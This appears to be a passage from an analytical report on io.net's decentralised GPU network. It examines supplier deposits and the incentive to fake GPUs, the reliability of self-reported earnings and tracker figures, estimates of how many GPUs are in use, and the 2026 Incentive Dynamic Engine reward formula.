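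A supplier who cheats without being caught gets the full deposit back 14 days after requesting it. If io.net caught one fake H100 in four and took the full deposit each time, the average loss per fake would have been $1,145 in August 2024 and $70 in September 2026. The actual chance of losing a deposit is unknown, but no slashing has been documented, so suppliers have little reason to assume it is high.

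The deposit also rises more slowly than the reward. An H100 earns 40 times as many hardware points as a gaming card with a multiplier of 0.25 but requires only ten times the deposit, because the minimum deposit is 200 IO. Faking an H100 therefore paid four times as much per token at risk as faking the gaming card, provided the fake could pass the test.

As long as io.net paid rewards as a set number of tokens, a falling token price reduced the dollar value of both the deposit and the gain from cheating. *Introducing the Incentive Dynamic Engine* describes the scheme io.net introduced in 2026 as offering "USD-targeted" rewards, which depend less on the token's price. If deposits remain fixed in IO while rewards follow the dollar, a fall in the token's price will make a fake GPU cheaper to set up without making it less profitable.

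## How much of the network is used and paid for?

Customer payments are a better guide to the use of io.net than any count of devices, because a fake GPU can earn rewards for its supplier but can't finish a customer's job. Payments also reflect the value of the hardware, whereas an idle gaming card and a busy H100 each add one to a GPU count. Payment figures can still mislead, because a company can give computing power away, do business with related parties, or report the same money at several stages. Nearly all of the payment figures for io.net also come from the company itself.

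### What Total Network Earnings records

io.net's main measure is Total Network Earnings, which it displays on IO Explorer. The company describes the system in *TNE On Chain*. A customer books a cluster, and the payment goes into escrow, where a program on the Solana blockchain holds it. The system records bookings and payments on the blockchain, where anyone can read them. io.net uses part of each transaction to buy IO on the open market and records that purchase too. If the customer paid in IO, there is no purchase to record.

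An August 2025 version of io.net's *TNE On Chain* describes a list of transactions, including refunds, each linked to its entry on Solscan. The dashboard now groups activity into reward periods called epochs, which visitors can filter by supplier ID or client ID.

The headline total is an estimate, not the sum of those payments. In both versions, io.net warns that it estimates total and daily earnings "based on compute provided, not actual payments or finalized settlements".

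Currency conversion also makes the earnings figures harder to interpret. io.net records all workloads in IO, even if the customer paid in another currency, and displays the values in USDC, a token designed to be worth one dollar. It doesn't say which day's exchange rate it uses. In a report that io.net commissioned, CoinDesk Research (2026) observed that daily earnings had moved broadly in line with the price of IO. Rising demand may have raised the token's price, but converting IO into dollars at the current price could produce the same pattern with no change in use.

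Even a complete list of payments would not reveal who the customers are. An outsider could use client IDs to see whether a few accounts make most of the payments, but the IDs don't show who owns each account, and one company could have several accounts.

The list also would not show whether a customer is independent of io.net. SolanaFloor's *io.net Crosses $20 Million in Total Network Earnings* describes a grant programme announced in June 2025 by the IOG Foundation, which is headed by io.net co-founder Tory Green. The foundation planned to give developers 20 million IO, and some would also get free or discounted computing on io.net. If a developer spends granted tokens on the network, the blockchain records a payment even though the money came from the foundation. Free computing may also count towards the total, since io.net bases it on the value of the computing provided rather than the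 money collected.

Suppliers could also rent their own machines. The old reward formula gave them almost nothing for doing so, but for a time a rented device could skip the proof-of-work test, so someone with a fake GPU might have had a reason to do it. There is no evidence that anyone did.

io.net has real outside customers. SolanaFloor names Leonardo AI, which belongs to the design company Canva, and the University of California, Berkeley, but doesn't say how much either spends.

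Finally, the total is not profit. io.net has to pay suppliers, and its guide gives no percentage for what it keeps.

### Hours and earnings since 2024

In April 2024, Hushky cited tens of thousands of compute hours a month. That summer, Green said the network had delivered more than 1 million hours over the previous year and signed 56 deals, but he did not give the deals' value. By December 2025, io.net was delivering about 1.4 million hours a month, according to Syndica's *Deep Dive* (2026), a monthly report on Solana networks by an infrastructure company. If io.net counted hours the same way throughout, monthly use had grown at least fourteenfold since the incident.

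In its *IO.net February 2025 Monthly Report* (2025), io.net reported average earnings of $69,000 a day and total earnings to date of $8.5 million, up from $6.6 million a month earlier. The $1.9 million increase matches 28 days at $69,000. But io.net also gave an annualized figure of $33.5 million, while $69,000 a day would come to about $25 million a year.

Syndica took its later monthly figures from io.net's website. It reported that revenue doubled to $2.5 million in June 2025 and fell 30% in July. Syndica's *Deep Dive* (2025) records another drop in September, of 35% to $842,000. The table converts these amounts to daily averages.

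| Period | Average earnings per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | $69,000 | io.net's monthly report |
| June 2025 | About $83,000 | $2.5 million for the month, Syndica |
| July 2025 | About $56,000 | 30% below June, Syndica |
| August 2025 | About $42,000 | Worked back from September's 35% fall |
| September 2025 | About $28,000 | $842,000 for the month, Syndica |
| October 2025 | About $30,000 | $931,000 for the month, Syndica |
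| March to June 2026 | $35,000 to $36,000 | CoinDesk Research |

The amounts can change after publication. Syndica called October's $931,000 an increase of 5%, but it is almost 11% more than the $842,000 Syndica had reported for September. The most likely explanation is that io.net's website had since revised the September figure upwards.

SolanaFloor reported on 21 October 2025 that total earnings had passed $20 million. That fits the monthly figures. Subtracting those figures and the $8.5 million from February leaves about $3.3 million for March and April, or $53,000 a day, which is between the averages for February and May. This is a useful check against careless errors, but not against a fault in io.net's own records, because every number came from the company. SolanaFloor also wrote that developers and organizations had "spent" the $20 million, a stronger claim than io.net's caveat about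 estimates supports. *Io.net unveils dynamic token model for DePIN AI GPUs* (Knowles, 2025) still gave the same round number on 12 December, reporting io.net's statement that it had handled more than $20 million in compute leases.

The spring 2026 figure of $35,000 to $36,000 a day comes from copies of CoinDesk Research's report. Crypto Breaking (2026) gives the same range in its summary, which makes a copying error unlikely but does not independently confirm the figure.

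### The $8 million contract

On 11 June 2026, io.net announced an $8 million contract, its largest so far. *io.net to Burn Up to 12M Tokens as Network Closes $8M Deal*, a sponsored release in The Defiant, puts the contract's contribution at about $650,000 a month, which implies a term of about a year. The release doesn't name the customer.

The contract's $650,000 a month averages about $21,400 a day, equal to 60% of the daily earnings that CoinDesk Research reported. CoinDesk Research called the contract "already live" but didn't say when it began. If the spring average included it in full, all other customers were bringing in only about $14,000 a day, half as much as in October 2025, and io.net depended heavily on one buyer. If the contract began in June, total earnings should have risen to about $57,000 a day.

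The release also describes the new token scheme as "backed by record revenue". Neither reading supports this, because even $57,000 a day is less than io.net reported for February 2025 and about a third below the average for June 2025. The claim could be true of a narrower measure, such as revenue from large contracts, but the release doesn't specify one.

In the release, io.net also reports a record volume of AI inference, which means running finished AI models for users. It says it processes over 4 billion tokens a day, which are fragments of text, unrelated to the IO token. At $1 per million tokens, that volume would bring in $4,000 a day, about a ninth of the spring average.

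### Why the trackers disagree

The tracker DePIN Pulse put io.net's annualized revenue at $2.7 million in April 2026. At $36,000 a day, it would have been about $13 million, nearly five times as much. "Revenue" can refer to several amounts along the path from the customer's payment to the destruction of tokens:

| Amount | What it measures | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Network earnings | Estimated value of the computing that customers used | $35,000 to $36,000 a day in spring 2026 |
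| io.net's share | What the company keeps after paying suppliers | None in io.net's guide |
| Repurchases | IO that io.net buys on the market with part of its revenue | $217,000 in January 2026 |
| Burns | IO that io.net permanently destroys | 12 million IO expected in the year from June 2026 |

DePIN Pulse may have counted repurchases as revenue. At the January rate Syndica reported, repurchases would total $2.6 million a year, almost the same as DePIN Pulse's figure. Alternatively, io.net may keep about a fifth of what customers pay, and DePIN Pulse may count only that part. In either case, both figures could be correct. However, the close match with a single month's repurchases does not establish how DePIN Pulse made its estimate.

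Repurchases are a poor measure of use because they depend partly on how customers pay. When customers pay in IO, io.net doesn't need to buy any. The company bought back $2.9 million worth of IO in the second half of 2025, an average of about $483,000 a month, but only about $189,000 worth in December, even though compute hours held steady.

Syndica's reports include io.net among the networks that distribute rewards on the blockchain, but leave it out of the combined revenue of Solana's DePIN networks because that total counts only revenue that Syndica can verify through token burns. When a customer pays Render, a rival GPU network, Render destroys a corresponding amount of its token, and Syndica converts the amount burned into dollars. Syndica copies io.net's revenue from the company's website and reports it separately.

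The omission makes a large difference. In June 2025, the six networks in Syndica's total earned $716,000 combined, while io.net reported $2.5 million. Render's burns came to $2.5 million for all of 2025, so io.net claimed to have earned as much in one month as Render did in a year. This might be true, but io.net's figure is self-reported, while Render's is based on token burns.

io.net was still missing from the total in April 2026, as Syndica shows. This is not a finding that its revenue is false. Burns have gaps of their own: NATIX, a mapping network, stopped burning tokens for two months and then burned $9,000 worth in one day, which by Syndica's method was its revenue for April. A burn proves that someone gave up tokens of a certain value. It doesn't prove that the person was an independent customer, or that the customer paid in the same month.

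### How many GPUs the payments could keep busy

Dividing io.net's hourly earnings by the hourly price of a GPU gives a rough estimate of how many GPUs are in use. At $36,000 a day, io.net earns $1,500 an hour. That would equal 750 GPUs rented around the clock at $2 an hour each, or 6,000 at $0.25. io.net's own prices cover an even wider range.

| Price | Dollars per hour | Processors in constant use |
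|---|---|---|
| A100, according to Hushky in May 2024 | $1.50 to $1.60 | About 940 to 1,000 |
| Average for September 2025, from revenue and compute hours | About $0.56 | About 2,700 |
| Apple M4 chips, at io.net's prices in April 2025 | $0.10 to $0.15 | 10,000 to 15,000 |

The calculation assumes that customers paid these prices without discounts and that all earnings came from renting processors by the hour. Income from inference or a large contract for expensive chips would lower the results, while discounts would raise them.

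The middle row is probably the closest, because it reflects the mix of hardware that customers used. It comes from dividing September's $842,000 by just under 1.5 million compute hours. The hours also allow an estimate that doesn't depend on price. December 2025 had 744 hours, so that month's 1.4 million compute hours would have kept about 1,900 GPUs busy throughout.

That estimate depends on what io.net means by a compute hour. If it means an hour on a whole machine, which can hold eight GPUs, as many as 15,000 GPUs could have been in use. But the average price would then be only about $0.07 per GPU-hour, less than io.net charged for its cheapest M4 chip, so most compute hours are probably hours on a single processor. Roughly 2,000 to 3,000 GPUs in use is therefore a reasonable estimate for late 2025 and early 2026, provided io.net's records are accurate.

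None of this is a utilization rate, the share of available GPU time that customers rent. io.net's guide to its earnings dashboard lists device hours and active devices but not utilization. The 2% that Own Your Mind called "utilisation" measured something else.

Earnings and supply figures for early 2025 give a rough range for utilization. io.net earned $69,000 a day in February, or $2,875 an hour, and had about 5,350 cluster-ready GPUs that quarter. If customers had rented all of them continuously, the average price would have been $0.54 an hour. At the A100 price of $1.50, the same earnings would have required about 1,900 GPUs, or 36% of the supply. Utilization could have been anywhere from about a third to nearly 100%, or lower if customers mostly rented chips more expensive than the A100. This range would not hold if io.net supplied some customers with servers outside the cluster-ready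 count.

Even 3,000 busy GPUs would be about 0.5% of the 564,306 that io.net's counter displayed in April 2024.

### The Incentive Dynamic Engine

On 11 June 2026, io.net changed how it pays suppliers. The old system gave out IO tokens on a fixed schedule, regardless of how much customers used the network. The new system, the Incentive Dynamic Engine, sets suppliers' pay in dollars and then calculates how many tokens cover that amount at the current price.

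io.net gives the formulas in *The Incentive Dynamic Engine (IDE)*. Each hour, the system multiplies the number of active GPUs by a target return plus operating costs. The result, *H*, is what io.net owes its suppliers. It then divides the revenue from customers, *R*, by *H* to get the "sustainability ratio".

Suppose there are 1,000 active GPUs and each should receive $1 an hour, so that *H* is $1,000. If customers pay $1,500, the ratio is 1.5 and $500 is left over. io.net uses at least half of this ($250 or more) to destroy IO. If customers pay only $800, the ratio is 0.8, and io.net covers the missing $200, first from a vault of reward tokens and then from a vault of customers' fees. Halving the price of IO would double the number of tokens needed to pay the suppliers.

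CryptoEcon Lab, a token research firm, simulated a 55% drop in demand and a 50% fall in the token's price. Suppliers' dollar income held up in both cases because the system drew on its reserves. io.net acknowledges that the reserves could shrink over time even under normal conditions if it releases new reward tokens too slowly.

The burns will not provide the independent measure of revenue that Syndica's method requires. According to CoinDesk Research, io.net burns at least half of the scheduled reward tokens even when the ratio is exactly 1 and revenue only just covers suppliers' pay. No customer has bought those tokens. The 12 million IO that io.net expects to burn in the first year were worth about $2 million at the June price, but the total doesn't show how much of that will come from customers. The release also gives 12 million as a minimum in one place and a maximum in another.

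The new formula also changes who pays for fake GPUs, a cost that honest suppliers bore in 2024. Now each GPU that io.net accepts as active raises *H*. If 250 fakes joined the 1,000 real GPUs in the example, io.net would owe $1,250 an hour instead of $1,000. Honest suppliers would still receive $1 an hour per GPU, but the surplus available for burning tokens would shrink from $500 to $250.
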